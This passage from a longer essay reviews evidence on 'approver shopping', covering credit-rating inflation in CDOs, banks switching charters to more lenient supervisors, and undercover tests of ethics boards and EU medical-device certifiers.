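Benmelech and Dlugosz's rival explanation is that the agencies' models underestimated how often borrowers default together. The value of a top tranche depends heavily on this. Suppose a pool holds 100 mortgages, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. If instead the default rate is 7 percent in normal times and 37 percent in a housing slump, and a slump has a one in ten chance of happening, the average is still 10 percent, but the top tranche has about a one in ten chance of losing money.

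A CDO that buys tranches from many such pools makes the error worse. A national fall in house prices damages all the pools at once, even though they look diversified because they contain different mortgages. In the CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined, mortgage and home-equity securities made up 70 percent of the assets on average, and other CDOs that also depended on housing made up another 19 percent. About three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006.

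The agencies had some warning. In 2003 the risk specialists Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai wrote that the models in use ignored the link between economic shocks and each borrower's chance of default. Moody's noticed the growing concentration in mortgages and adopted a new method in 2004 to address it. Arturo Cifuentes, who testified to the Senate about the agencies in 2008, said a rough calculation suggested that the new method used more relaxed assumptions than the old one. He called this inconclusive, and Benmelech and Dlugosz describe their own evidence on model error as anecdotal.

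Still, shopping for a single rating cannot explain why so many tranches with two or three ratings failed, and a shared error can. A shared error also fits the sharp rise in downgrades in 2002 and 2003. Nearly 30 percent of those downgrades hit CDOs of high-yield corporate bonds, whose models had not accounted for how badly such bonds would do in a recession.

The two explanations can also work together. If issuers know that one agency's model contains a larger error than the others', they will take their business to that agency. S&P's assumption about industries was a modelling error that also attracted shoppers.

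### Agencies that already favour a firm

Kronlund estimated how agencies would probably have rated ordinary corporate bonds that they did not rate. Agencies differ persistently in how favourably they rate a particular firm's bonds, so he estimated each agency's usual bias for that firm and then checked which agencies rated its new bonds. Agencies with a favourable bias were more likely to rate a new bond, and the pattern was strongest for bonds with only one rating.

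This is better evidence of choice than a count of ratings, but a firm might use the agency that rates it higher because that agency understands its business best, in which case the higher rating would be correct. Kronlund's results are evidence against this explanation, because bonds with ratings biased upward were more likely to be downgraded and to default, which is consistent with the higher yields investors demanded on them.

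He also found that issuers often delayed less favourable ratings until after a bond had been sold. Moody's and S&P both have a policy of rating essentially all taxable corporate bonds that firms issue publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, argue that this policy leaves corporate issuers little opportunity to shop. But an issuer that cannot stop a harsh rating from appearing still gains if it appears too late to affect the sale price.

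### Why issuers buy a third rating

Most large corporate issuers have ratings from Moody's and S&P. For many years, Fitch rated bonds only at the issuer's request, and its ratings were on average higher than those of the other two. In 1995 it told issuers that it would start rating many of them without being asked, to correct what it called the "misperception" that its ratings were higher. It blamed this misperception on its policy of rating only on request. Fitch was describing a selection effect, in which even an unbiased agency will look generous if only issuers who expect a good rating ask for one.

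Mählmann, in *Do bond issuers shop for a better credit rating?*, tested whether selection was the full explanation. His data covered 15,709 US bond issuers between 1999 and 2004. All had ratings from both Moody's and S&P, and 3,268 also had one from Fitch. He considered two reasons why an issuer might expect a higher rating from Fitch. Moody's and S&P might have carelessly underrated the firm, in which case a third rating would correct the error. Or Fitch might have been willing to be lenient, because an issuer that already has two ratings can credibly refuse to buy a third unless it is higher.

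To test whether issuers were shopping for lenient ratings or Fitch was correcting mistakes, Mählmann modelled the rating Fitch would be expected to give each issuer, the issuer's decision to buy one, and the default risk at each Fitch grade. If Fitch had been correcting mistakes, a given grade should have meant the same risk for every issuer. Instead, the risk at a given grade was significantly higher among issuers that had bought a Fitch rating. Mählmann concludes that issuers did shop and that Fitch lowered its standards only for selected customers. The comparison depends on how well he predicted the ratings Fitch would have given to issuers it had not rated, which nobody can observe.

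Rules for combining ratings gave issuers another reason to go to Fitch. Between 2000 and 2008, the most common rule classified a bond with two ratings by the lower one and a bond with three ratings by the middle one, so a third rating could improve a bond's classification but never worsen it. Suppose S&P rates a bond BBB−, the lowest investment grade, and Moody's rates it one notch lower. With those two ratings, the bond is junk. If Fitch adds a BBB−, the middle rating is BBB− and the bond becomes investment grade. If Fitch rates it BB instead, the middle rating is the one from Moody's and the bond stays junk.

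Basel II, the international capital rules for banks, contained a similar incentive. In Mählmann's example, a firm has an A from S&P and the equivalent of BBB+ from Moody's, so a bank lending to the firm must apply a risk weight of 100 percent when calculating how much capital the bank needs. A sufficiently high rating from Fitch cuts the weight to 50 percent, even though the other two ratings stay the same.

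In *Tiebreaker*, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009) examined what issuers gained by adding a Fitch rating to a bond. About a quarter of the added ratings improved the bond's classification. When Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, Fitch's rating decided its classification. The yield fell by 0.4 percentage points if Fitch rated the bond investment grade and did not change if Fitch rated it junk. On a $500 million bond, that difference is worth $2 million a year. Away from the boundary between investment grade and junk, adding a Fitch rating had no detectable effect on yields.

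Fitch's rating seems to have mattered to investors because it changed who could easily hold the bond, not because it added information about the firm. A US life insurer, for example, had to hold more than three times as much capital against a BB bond as against a BBB one. Bongaerts and colleagues found that Fitch's ratings did not improve default predictions based on Moody's and S&P ratings, though those ratings did improve predictions based on Fitch's.

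The paper calls this regulatory certification and finds only suggestive evidence of shopping, all of it near the boundary between investment grade and junk. Fitch's ratings were more optimistic there than elsewhere on the scale, and an issuer would gain most from optimism at that boundary. The distinction between certification and shopping matters less for approver shopping, where the applicant wants an approval that the rules accept.

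### Ratings that issuers could not suppress

Bolton and colleagues had suggested looking for catering in corporate bonds, where issuers have little room to shop. Becker and Milbourn used these bonds to study how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed as Fitch grew.

In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water and other transport. Becker and Milbourn used these differences in growth to compare periods of weaker and stronger competition, controlling for fixed differences between industries and for trends common to all of them.

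As Fitch's share grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less closely related to the yields that investors demanded. They also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, where Fitch had a small share, firms that S&P rated junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. (The small and large shares here are the 25th and 75th percentiles.)

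Becker and Milbourn give a reason to think that shopping did not cause this rise. The individual bonds that Fitch rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from Moody's and S&P, as one would expect if issuers unhappy with those two turned to Fitch. But in industries where Fitch was strong, ratings from Moody's and S&P were higher. The selection of bonds pushed the figures down, so it could not have produced the rise and may have hidden part of it.

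They attribute the decline to reputation being worth less to an agency once a new competitor reduces its future profits. This differs slightly from lowering a standard to win a particular customer, though the result is similar.

The main difficulty is that Fitch did not gain customers at random. It may have grown fastest in industries where default was becoming harder to predict anyway. Becker and Milbourn checked this by predicting defaults from company accounts, and found that these predictions were no less accurate where Fitch was strong. They also predicted Fitch's later growth from its 1995 share in each industry, so that events near the end of the period could not influence the measure of competition. Neither check rules out every hidden difference between industries. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the relationship, comparing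 the view that competition for issuers' fees inflates ratings with the view that agencies do not sacrifice their reputations in this way.

Competition may also have different effects in other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite a study which found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that one agency had dominated. They also cite evidence that competition improved the work of equity analysts. Investors pay for those analysts indirectly and can check their short-term forecasts quickly, whereas it may take ten or twenty years to find out whether a bond's rating was right.

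### What the agencies' own models implied

Catering should also produce a gap between the rating an agency gives and the rating its own methods support. Griffin and colleagues looked for such gaps in CDOs, starting with 2,790 issued between 1997 and 2007, whose AAA tranches were worth $1.8 trillion. Moody's and S&P had both rated about 85 percent of those tranches by value. When both agencies had rated a tranche and at least one rated it AAA, the other nearly always did too.

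If shopping alone explained the ratings, deals with two AAA ratings should do better than deals with one. Investors priced CDOs as if this were true, demanding about 5 basis points more yield when there was only one rating. In a smaller sample with full price data, the premium was 4 basis points, or about $1.5 million on a deal of average size. A rating cost about $500,000, so the lower yield alone made a second rating worth buying.

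But the deals with one rating did better. Griffin and colleagues looked at events of default, which are breaches of conditions set in a deal's prospectus, such as a failure to pay interest. The odds of such an event were about 63 percent lower for CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies, after allowing for the year, the type of assets and the yield at issue. The gap was concentrated in deals from 2006 and 2007. It seems that investors, trying to protect themselves against shopping, paid extra for deals on which both agencies had been too generous.

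This result appears to contradict Benmelech and Dlugosz, but they followed the tranches that CDOs held as assets, while Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs themselves. The earlier data also ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades, while the later data ran to June 2010. When Griffin and colleagues looked only at CDOs of asset-backed securities, the type in the earlier study, they still found that deals with one rating did better. However, only about 11 percent of their deals had a single rating, and issuers may have sought second ratings for their weaker deals.

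Griffin and colleagues therefore examined 716 CDOs that both agencies had rated and for which they could recover each agency's assumptions. Although the AAA ratings matched, the agencies' estimates of how likely a deal's assets were to default differed by 30 percent on average, and their estimates of how correlated those defaults were differed by 57 percent. When the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through a copy of S&P's model, the share of a deal that qualified as AAA differed by an average of 6 percentage points.

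The agencies reached the same ratings by departing from their models. If a model supported a AAA tranche covering 70 percent of a deal and the agency approved 80 percent, Griffin and colleagues counted an adjustment of 10 points. They found that S&P adjusted upward by about 7 points when Moody's model allowed 10 points more AAA than S&P's, and Moody's adjusted upward by about 3.5 points when S&P's model allowed 10 points more.

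The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but a banker could tell one agency what another had indicated. Gary Witt, another former manager at Moody's, told the inquiry commission that underwriters, the banks that put the deals together, were more than willing to threaten to drop an agency from a deal.

A possible innocent explanation is that both agencies knew things their models left out, such as the skill of a CDO's manager, and so reached similar conclusions. If so, each agency should have adjusted downward as readily as upward, whereas an agency catering to its clients would have no reason to become stricter because its competitor was strict. The evidence is mixed. Moody's upward response was larger than its downward one, but the difference could have been due to chance. S&P adjusted significantly in both directions. Griffin and colleagues suggest that bankers often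 designed deals around Moody's model, which was more lenient on average. In those deals, S&P would appear to have adjusted downward whenever its own model allowed more AAA than the banker asked for.

Both agencies' adjustments predicted their own later downgrades, though deals with large upward adjustments should have held up well if the adjustments had reflected useful knowledge. When S&P had first judged a deal's assets to be riskier than Moody's had, it later downgraded the deal further than Moody's did. The agencies seem to have set aside real doubts to match each other, then returned to them once the deals were failing. This is good evidence of catering, but shopping still played a part, because an agency only needs to match a competitor if the issuer can go elsewhere.

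### After the crisis

If catering made a second rating worthless before 2008, the second rating should have regained some value once agencies became more careful. In a student thesis, Owlett (2016) repeated parts of the CDO research on post-crisis deals and found a pattern closer to what shopping predicts. CDOs with two ratings had fewer downgrades than those with one, so investors were right to accept lower yields on them. The number of CDOs with a single rating had also risen sharply, and S&P and Moody's disagreed less often about which tranches deserved AAA.

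Owlett suggests that bankers had become more cautious about formally requesting several ratings and were sounding out agencies informally. That would make shopping harder to detect, because when an agency gives a discouraging answer by telephone, there is no hidden rating to find. Comparing ratings from before and after the crisis is weak evidence on its own, because the later deals differed from the earlier ones in more than their ratings.

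Competition between agencies has not always raised ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, as Becker and Milbourn found for companies, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have been relatively lenient to win business. The paper also finds that greater pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

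## Records of banks that chose their regulator

A bank's change of charter is public, unlike an issuer's decision to drop an unfavourable credit rating. Supervisory ratings are confidential, but Federal Reserve economists can use them to check whether a bank's rating improved after it moved. It is harder to tell whether the move caused the improvement, and whether the new supervisor was too lenient or the old one too strict.

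### Countrywide's move

In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide gave up its national bank charter and became a thrift, a savings institution that specialises in home loans. This moved it from supervision by the OCC and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to supervision by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which Congress later abolished. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) cites the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission for the reasons behind the move. The OCC had begun to scrutinise property appraisals more closely, and the Fed had criticised option ARMs, adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest due, so that the debt grows.

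The OTS had a financial reason to welcome Countrywide, since it relied mainly on fees, as the OCC did, and its fee income was falling. One large bank can provide much of such an agency's revenue. New York's banking department lost 27 percent of its revenue when JPMorgan Chase moved to a national charter in 2004, according to Rosen's *Switching primary federal regulators* (2005). The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* alleges that both the OTS and the OCC came to see banks as customers and avoided actions that might make one leave. Countrywide's case only partly fits this allegation, since the OCC did press the bank and then lost it.

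After the move, the OTS let Countrywide change the terms of problem loans and put off foreclosures. Mullin writes that this made Countrywide's finances look healthier to outsiders than they were.

In a 2009 article defending competition among regulators, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that Countrywide's failure was already "baked in the cake" when it acquired a thrift, and that the thrift was a very small part of its balance sheet. The point about timing is good, because a supervisor that took over in 2007 cannot have caused losses on loans made in 2005. Countrywide is therefore evidence that a large lender could escape supervisors who objected to its practices, but not of whether staying would have changed the outcome or how many other banks moved for similar reasons.

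### Ratings after a change of charter

Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, looked for a general pattern in examinations of small commercial banks between 1993 and 2012. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (no concern) to 5 (needs immediate attention). Supervisors consider a bank rated 1 or 2 fundamentally sound. The consequences of a poor rating begin at 3, so Rezende concentrated on the boundary between 2 and 3.

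Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with roughly two-thirds of those that switched to a state charter. Among state banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating, compared with about half of those that switched.

However, this gap could arise without any favouritism, because banks that switch differ from banks that stay. Regulators are supposed to turn away unsound applicants, so the banks that succeed in switching may be healthier. Two supervisors may also disagree about a bank in good faith, and the bank will then tend to end up with the one that rates it higher. That would still be approver shopping if the bank moved to get the better rating.

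To separate the effect of switching regulators from the effect of a bank's health, Rezende needed a reason for switching that had no other connection with ratings. He used the supervision fees charged by the OCC and the states, which depend mainly on a bank's size and sometimes jump at arbitrary points. Under the 2012 schedules, New York charged a bank with just under $50 million in assets about $13,000 a year, and a bank just over that line about $36,700. The OCC would have charged either bank about $30,900. A state charter was therefore cheaper just below the line and a national charter was cheaper just above it, though banks on the two sides were probably about equally sound. If banks that switch because of fees also get better ratings, their health is unlikely to be the reason.

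Actual fees can also rise when a bank's rating worsens, which would have distorted the comparison, so Rezende calculated what each bank would have paid with a good rating and no affiliated banks. He controlled separately for size. Fees influenced the choice. When the OCC's fees rose by one standard deviation relative to the state's, the share of national banks converting to a state charter each year increased from 1.59 to 2.22 percent.

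Rezende first controlled for each bank's finances but left out the fees. A national bank that kept its charter had a 12 percent chance of a rating of 3 or worse, and switching cut this to 5 percent. For state banks that switched to a national charter, the chance fell from 13 to 4 percent. When he added the fees, the chance after switching fell to almost zero in both directions.

The near-zero figures are less reliable than the others. Rezende attributes most of the difference between the two sets of results to the mathematical form of the second model, because the estimates hardly changed when he used different fees. He also had to apply the states' 2013 fee schedules to all the earlier years. The second model suggests that switchers had hidden weaknesses, the opposite of what we would expect if regulators admitted only the healthiest banks, but this finding depends on the same mathematical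 assumptions.

If supervisors overrate banks that have recently switched to them, those banks should fail more often than others with the same rating, and they did. Among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had switched in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012 as those that had not. Among banks rated 2, they were about 50 percent more likely. Over a longer period, after controlling for ratings and finances, recent switchers had a 0.74 percent chance of failing in a given year, compared with 0.27 percent for other banks.

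Rezende also ran this last analysis without the ratings. Switchers still appeared about 2.2 times as likely to fail, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. With ratings included, the figure was 2.7 and statistically significant. He takes the increase as further support for his view that switchers' ratings were too good. The increase is small, though, and he notes that supervisory ratings were not meant to predict failure. He also doesn't claim that switching made banks fail, since riskier banks may be more inclined to switch.

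### Why newcomers might get better ratings

Banks' ratings improved whether they moved from a state supervisor to the OCC or the other way. If state supervisors were simply more lenient than the OCC, banks moving to the OCC should have received worse ratings. Rezende considers the results consistent with supervisors competing for banks by rating newcomers generously, which would be catering, but does not claim to have proved it. The results would also fit banks moving to whichever supervisor happened to rate them higher.

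A new supervisor may also know less about a bank than the old one did. The OCC examined Vineyard Bank and gave it a 2 before the bank moved from state supervision to the OCC in 2006. The bank failed in 2009. An OCC official later told government auditors that the agency had been unaware of some measures the previous regulators had taken to address the bank's problems, and that knowing about them would have affected the rating.

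In other cases the new supervisor is slow. OCC examiners found "significant weaknesses" at Silverton Bank in May 2007, but the agency kept the bank's rating at 2 and let it convert that August. The next full examination was in June 2008, 17 months after the Fed's last one, although the rules allowed no more than 12. The OCC then gave Silverton a 5, and the bank failed the following year. The auditors concluded that the OCC should have postponed the conversion until Silverton had dealt with the weaknesses.

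Colonial Bank's change of regulator in 2008 shows that sharing information may not be enough. The OCC coordinated the handover with Colonial's new supervisors, but it had not yet put its latest findings in a formal examination report or imposed the order it was drafting. The new supervisors closed the bank 14 months later.

### Examiners on a fixed schedule

Agarwal and colleagues measured leniency where banks could not choose their examiner. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns at most state-chartered banks in good condition, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Congress wanted to spare these banks two examinations in the same year. The turns follow a fixed schedule, so there is no reason to expect a bank to be in worse shape when the federal examiners arrive than when the state examiners do. A consistent gap between their ratings of the same bank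 therefore suggests that the examiners differ.

The study covers 1996 to 2010. The federal examiners came from the Fed or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). If state and federal examiners were equally strict, each would account for about half of all rating changes.

| Federal examiner at the bank | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 73% | 35% |
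| FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| All banks | 62% | 45% |

Federal examiners also made 69 percent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest in the grade for a bank's management, which probably leaves the most to an examiner's judgement. Most examinations left ratings unchanged, however. In one calculation, federal examiners downgraded a net total of about 7 percent of banks, and state examiners upgraded a net total of about 5 percent at the next examination.

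The true gap may be larger, because banks seem to have prepared for the stricter examiners. Their expenses, profits and reported bad loans began to change in the two quarters before a federal examination. After federal examiners took over, banks held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits. Their lending growth did not slow, so the extra strictness does not seem to have restricted credit, at least in the short run.

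The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012), which represents the state officials, objected to a 2012 version of the study. It argued that state and federal examiners coordinate so closely that a rating often cannot be credited to one of them, and that they decide on the rating together when they examine a bank jointly. But coordination should make ratings more alike, so it more likely narrowed the gap than created it. Agarwal and colleagues got the same results when they left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which the two agencies usually examine jointly.

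CSBS also rejected the assumption that the harsher rating must be correct. It argued that state examiners know the local economy and that a bank can fix a problem without a downgrade. A state upgrade after a federal downgrade may only mean that the bank has fixed what the federal examiners found, so the upgrades are weaker evidence of leniency than the downgrades.

Agarwal and colleagues judged which examiners were right by looking at what happened to the banks. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed and where banks had repaid less of their bailout money. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation larger was also 40 percent more likely to end up with a rating of 4 or 5. This result held after controlling for how large past disagreements were, whichever examiner was stricter, so the gap does not seem to come from complicated banks on which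 examiners disagreed in both directions. These findings favour the federal examiners, though Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the link may not be causal and that some failures result from useful risk-taking.

Leniency also seems to have had more to do with local conditions than with corruption. State examiners were about 50 percent more lenient, relative to federal examiners, when state unemployment was one standard deviation higher, perhaps because they feared that a crackdown would lead to local job losses. States that spent less on training were also more lenient. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) suggested that the banking industry's influence over regulators explained some of the differences between states, a suggestion CSBS called insulting. The 2013 version reports no support for corruption as a cause, including the idea that examiners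 go easy on banks because they hope to work for them.

The fixed schedule shows that supervisors differed in leniency, one condition for shopping. Agarwal and colleagues report that the gap was related to where banks entered or relocated, but the schedule itself does not show that banks took advantage of it. The study's main comparison also leaves out national banks, so it cannot show how the OCC's standards compared with the states'. A bank that left the OCC for a state charter would still have had about every other examination done by the Fed or the FDIC.

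### Leaving a supervisor for other reasons

Banks also have ordinary reasons to switch. Rosen counted 2,298 changes of federal regulator between 1977 and 2003. About a third followed a merger, because merging banks with different regulators have to choose one. Managers usually told him, or said publicly, that they wanted new powers, lower compliance costs or easier expansion. In 1990, for example, Chase Manhattan changed the regulator of its Delaware bank so it could sell insurance.

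Rosen also suggests that some banks leave because their examiners want a "quiet life". An examiner gets the blame if a bank fails but little credit if a new line of business succeeds. Some examiners may therefore discourage any change that makes a bank harder to assess, even when the change is sound. If so, the bank has good reason to look for a supervisor who is willing to assess the change.

Rosen tested whether switching regulators was harmful by following banks for five years after a switch, excluding those that had recently merged. Their annual return on assets rose by 0.09 percentage points from the year before the switch, or about a tenth of its usual level. The whole improvement came from switches after 1991. Over the full period, Rosen's model predicted that 1.82 percent of switchers would fail within five years, given their condition at the time of the switch, and 1.46 percent did,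 a difference that was not statistically significant. He concluded that competition among regulators had been beneficial, at least after 1991, because banks earned more without failing more often.

This is fair evidence that many switches were harmless, but weaker evidence for the quiet-life explanation, because Rosen could not observe how hard examiners worked. Banks did change before they switched, borrowing more relative to their capital and holding fewer loans. But Rosen also says loans take examiners more effort than other assets, so a bank with fewer loans should have been easier to supervise.

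The failure test also covers a period when few banks failed. For switches between 1992 and 2001, Rosen reports an actual failure rate of 0.17 percent, which is only one or two failures among the thousand or so switches in his yearly counts. These banks also operated with less capital after switching, which can raise returns in good years and cause failures in bad ones. In a different version of the analysis, banks that switched after 1991 did fail more often than others with similar accounts. Rosen attributes this to their higher returns after the switch, which meant the model compared them with unusually profitable banks.

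Rezende's data include the crisis, when far more banks failed, and he compares banks with the same supervisory rating, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Both findings could be right if most banks switch for business reasons and a minority switch to escape criticism, since the minority would barely affect the failure figures until a downturn.

Between the crisis and 2019, about 25 banks a year moved from national to state charters and about two a year moved the other way, according to Mullin. Most of these banks were small. Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor, told him that a state regulator is more likely than a federal one to answer a small bank's phone call.

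### Failures without a choice of regulator

Defenders of competition among regulators point to banks that failed even though they could not choose their supervisor. The Cato Institute gives the example of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in Britain, which had a single bank supervisor. It argues that if such competition had driven the global financial crisis, most of the world would have escaped. It adds that American thrifts failed in large numbers during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when they could not change charter without also changing their business.

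Some of the worst American lending also took place outside the banks. The OCC's *Comptroller Dugan Testifies Before the FCIC* (2010) reports that John Dugan, the agency's head, blamed poor lending standards, particularly at nonbank lenders with little or no regulation. Dugan had an interest in shifting blame away from the banks his agency supervised. A lender that operates without a bank charter has also avoided bank supervisors altogether, so poor lending by nonbanks is hardly evidence that letting lenders choose their regulator is safe.

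These examples show that banks can fail without any choice of regulator, so charter shopping does not explain the whole crisis, but they do not show that choice is harmless. A fall in house prices can ruin a badly run lender whoever supervises it, but the lender may be more likely to fail if it can leave a supervisor that tells it to stop its bad practices. Comparing countries does not settle the matter either, because Canada and Britain both had consolidated supervision, and Canada came through the crisis relatively well while Britain did not. Rezende's comparison is more useful because it is between American banks that switched regulators and American banks with the same rating that did not.

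The Cato Institute's other main argument is that several regulators bring different points of view, and that a single one might silence useful dissent. Wilmarth also credits state officials with warning of problems during the 2000s. But a country can have several supervisors without letting banks choose among them. State-chartered banks already get opinions from two supervisors, who take turns examining them, and the banks do not choose which one comes next.

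Competition might also do less harm if lenient supervisors had to bear the cost of bank failures. Mullin describes a 2002 analysis in which John Weinberg, an economist at the Richmond Fed, found that regulators compete by lowering their standards when they collect fees from banks but do not pay when banks fail. Weinberg also found that competition can work well if each regulator bears the cost of insuring deposits. The Cato Institute proposed the simpler remedy of basing a bank's deposit insurance premium on the losses of banks with the same type of charter, so that a bank would pay more for joining a group with a poor record. However, premiums under a newly lenient supervisor would not rise until its banks began to fail, and Silverton kept its good rating until the year before it collapsed.

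## Inquiries and undercover tests of ethics boards and device certifiers

A researcher who takes a rejected study to a second ethics board leaves fewer records than a bank that changes its charter. To find out whether researchers shop among boards, the US FDA asked the people involved, and GAO, the congressional auditor, sent boards a fake study. In 2012 a British medical journal and a newspaper used GAO's method on the private organisations that certify medical devices in Europe.

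### The inquiry into IRB shopping

The health department's inspector general based her 1998 warning about IRB shopping on what her office had heard, and she did not estimate how often it happened. She still recommended a rule requiring sponsors and researchers to tell each board about any earlier reviews, and she expected the rule to matter most for those who used independent boards.

In March 2002 the FDA published eight questions about such a rule, starting with how common IRB shopping was. The others show how hard the rule would be to write. Several researchers may run the same protocol at different hospitals, so the FDA asked whether one should have to report a refusal that another had received. It was also unclear what counted as an unfavourable review, since a board can refuse a protocol outright, approve it with conditions or ask for large changes. A second board would need the first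 board's reasons to judge whether they were sound, but boards did not generally have to record why they had approved a study. And if applicants had to inform only the next board, the FDA would have trouble catching those who did not.

IRB Advisor reported some of the replies. Helen Panageas of Winthrop-University Hospital in New York supported disclosure, saying that boards and researchers were "operating in a vacuum" without it. Two executives at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline saw no need for a rule without substantive evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate. The American Society of Gene Therapy worried that if a board approved a trial that another board had refused, and a participant was then harmed, lawyers might use the earlier refusal against the hospital in a lawsuit. Stacey Berg, who chaired the boards at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, wrote that a board gains nothing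 from learning that another board approved a protocol, because every board must review every protocol completely.

Berg's argument is stronger for approvals than for refusals. A second board can review a study completely and still miss a problem, and learning of the first board's refusal may help it see where to look. The FDA's notice gives the example of a board that refuses a study because one member knows of animal experiments showing a greater risk than the consent form states. A second board without that member's expertise could read the whole protocol carefully and not find the problem.

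The FDA received 55 comments. Most came from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of IRB shopping and did not think it a significant problem. Many also feared that a system for passing reviews between boards would add work and delay studies without protecting participants any better. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees research that the health department funds or conducts, told the FDA that it had no reason to believe shopping happened regularly. The FDA withdrew the proposal in January 2006, concluding that IRB shopping either did not occur or was not a big enough problem to justify a rule.

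The lack of first-hand reports of IRB shopping was weak evidence, because hardly anyone was in a position to see it. A board that refuses a study doesn't know where the applicant goes next, and the next board doesn't know about the refusal. Only the applicant knows both, and has little reason to tell a regulator. No agency collected refusals, so nobody could match them with later approvals.

Suppose a board has a 5 percent chance of finding out that a given protocol has already failed elsewhere. If it received ten such protocols, it would have a 60 percent chance of missing them all. The board is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely to report no cases if it received none as if it received ten, so such a report is weak evidence that no shopping occurred.

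The FDA's conclusion may still have been right. Boards often ask for changes instead of refusing, and a sponsor may find it easier to make the changes than to start again elsewhere. Boards know their own workload, so the comments were good evidence about the burden of a rule, but poor evidence about how often anyone would have broken it.

### GAO's fictitious study

Medical Device Daily reports that a House committee began investigating ethics boards in 2007, after learning that a board called Copernicus had let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud. The committee asked GAO to test the review system undercover.

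GAO's investigators wrote a protocol that was deliberately vague about parts of the study and described animal tests that had never taken place. They sent it with a forged medical licence and an invented career for the lead researcher. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices, which would normally need the FDA's permission as well as a board's. The investigators got round this by claiming, to the board that later approved the study, that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. The board did not check, although according to Kutz a quick search of the FDA's online database would have turned up no such clearance.

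That board discussed the study at a full meeting and asked the company only to rewrite the consent form so that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand it. The investigators rewrote the form using medical information from the internet, and the board approved the study unanimously. The board had not seen the animal results, telephoned the company or met anyone who worked there.

The other two boards asked for things that the investigators did not have the expertise to invent. One wanted the results of the animal tests, and its manager said in a later interview that she had worried the device could cause infection or even sepsis. The other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and asked about the timing and location of the tests. One of its members later told an interviewer that the protocol contained no evidence that the device was safe to implant.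 The three boards judged the science very differently, but none questioned the forged licence or the invented career, so asking for more approvals of this kind would not have exposed the researcher.

The approving board, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, was an established business. The health department's website listed it in more than 70 of the agreements that researchers must file to receive federal money, and it had approved trials for major drug companies. It advertised fast reviews and a "triple check" for quality.

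After the test, the FDA sent Coast a warning letter listing five "serious violations", according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) reports that Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products and to stop enrolling people in existing ones. Coast planned to correct the problems, but within weeks announced it would close. It would close as soon as other boards had taken over its protocols, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

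The investigators also set up a fake ethics board, with invented officials, a website and a mailbox for an address. Its advertisements promised "Fast Approval!" and flexibility. A real company sent it a protocol and asked it to approve a new clinic as a site for an ongoing trial of invasive surgery. Five other companies made enquiries. The fake board could have authorised the new site without registering with any federal agency, because the research was privately funded and involved no product that the FDA regulates. GAO told the company that it could not help and destroyed the documents.

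The health department registered the fake board. It also accepted the fake device company's formal promise to follow federal rules, in which the company named the fake board as its reviewer. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 of these promises a month and did not check whether the information was true. Officials told GAO that further checks would not be worthwhile even if they had more staff. Kutz noted that the fake company could have had its study approved by the fake board. An applicant could therefore create its own approver instead of shopping for one.

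### A fake hip in Europe

To sell a high-risk medical device in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. A certificate from any notified body allows the manufacturer to put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

In 2012 reporters working for the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph posed as a Chinese company with a new all-metal hip implant. They modelled it on an implant recalled in 2010 for safety reasons, and they wrote in its file that tests had shown the new implant produced potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. They asked 14 of the 78 notified bodies, in five countries, for quotations. Prices for a certificate ranged from €2,750 to €50,000.

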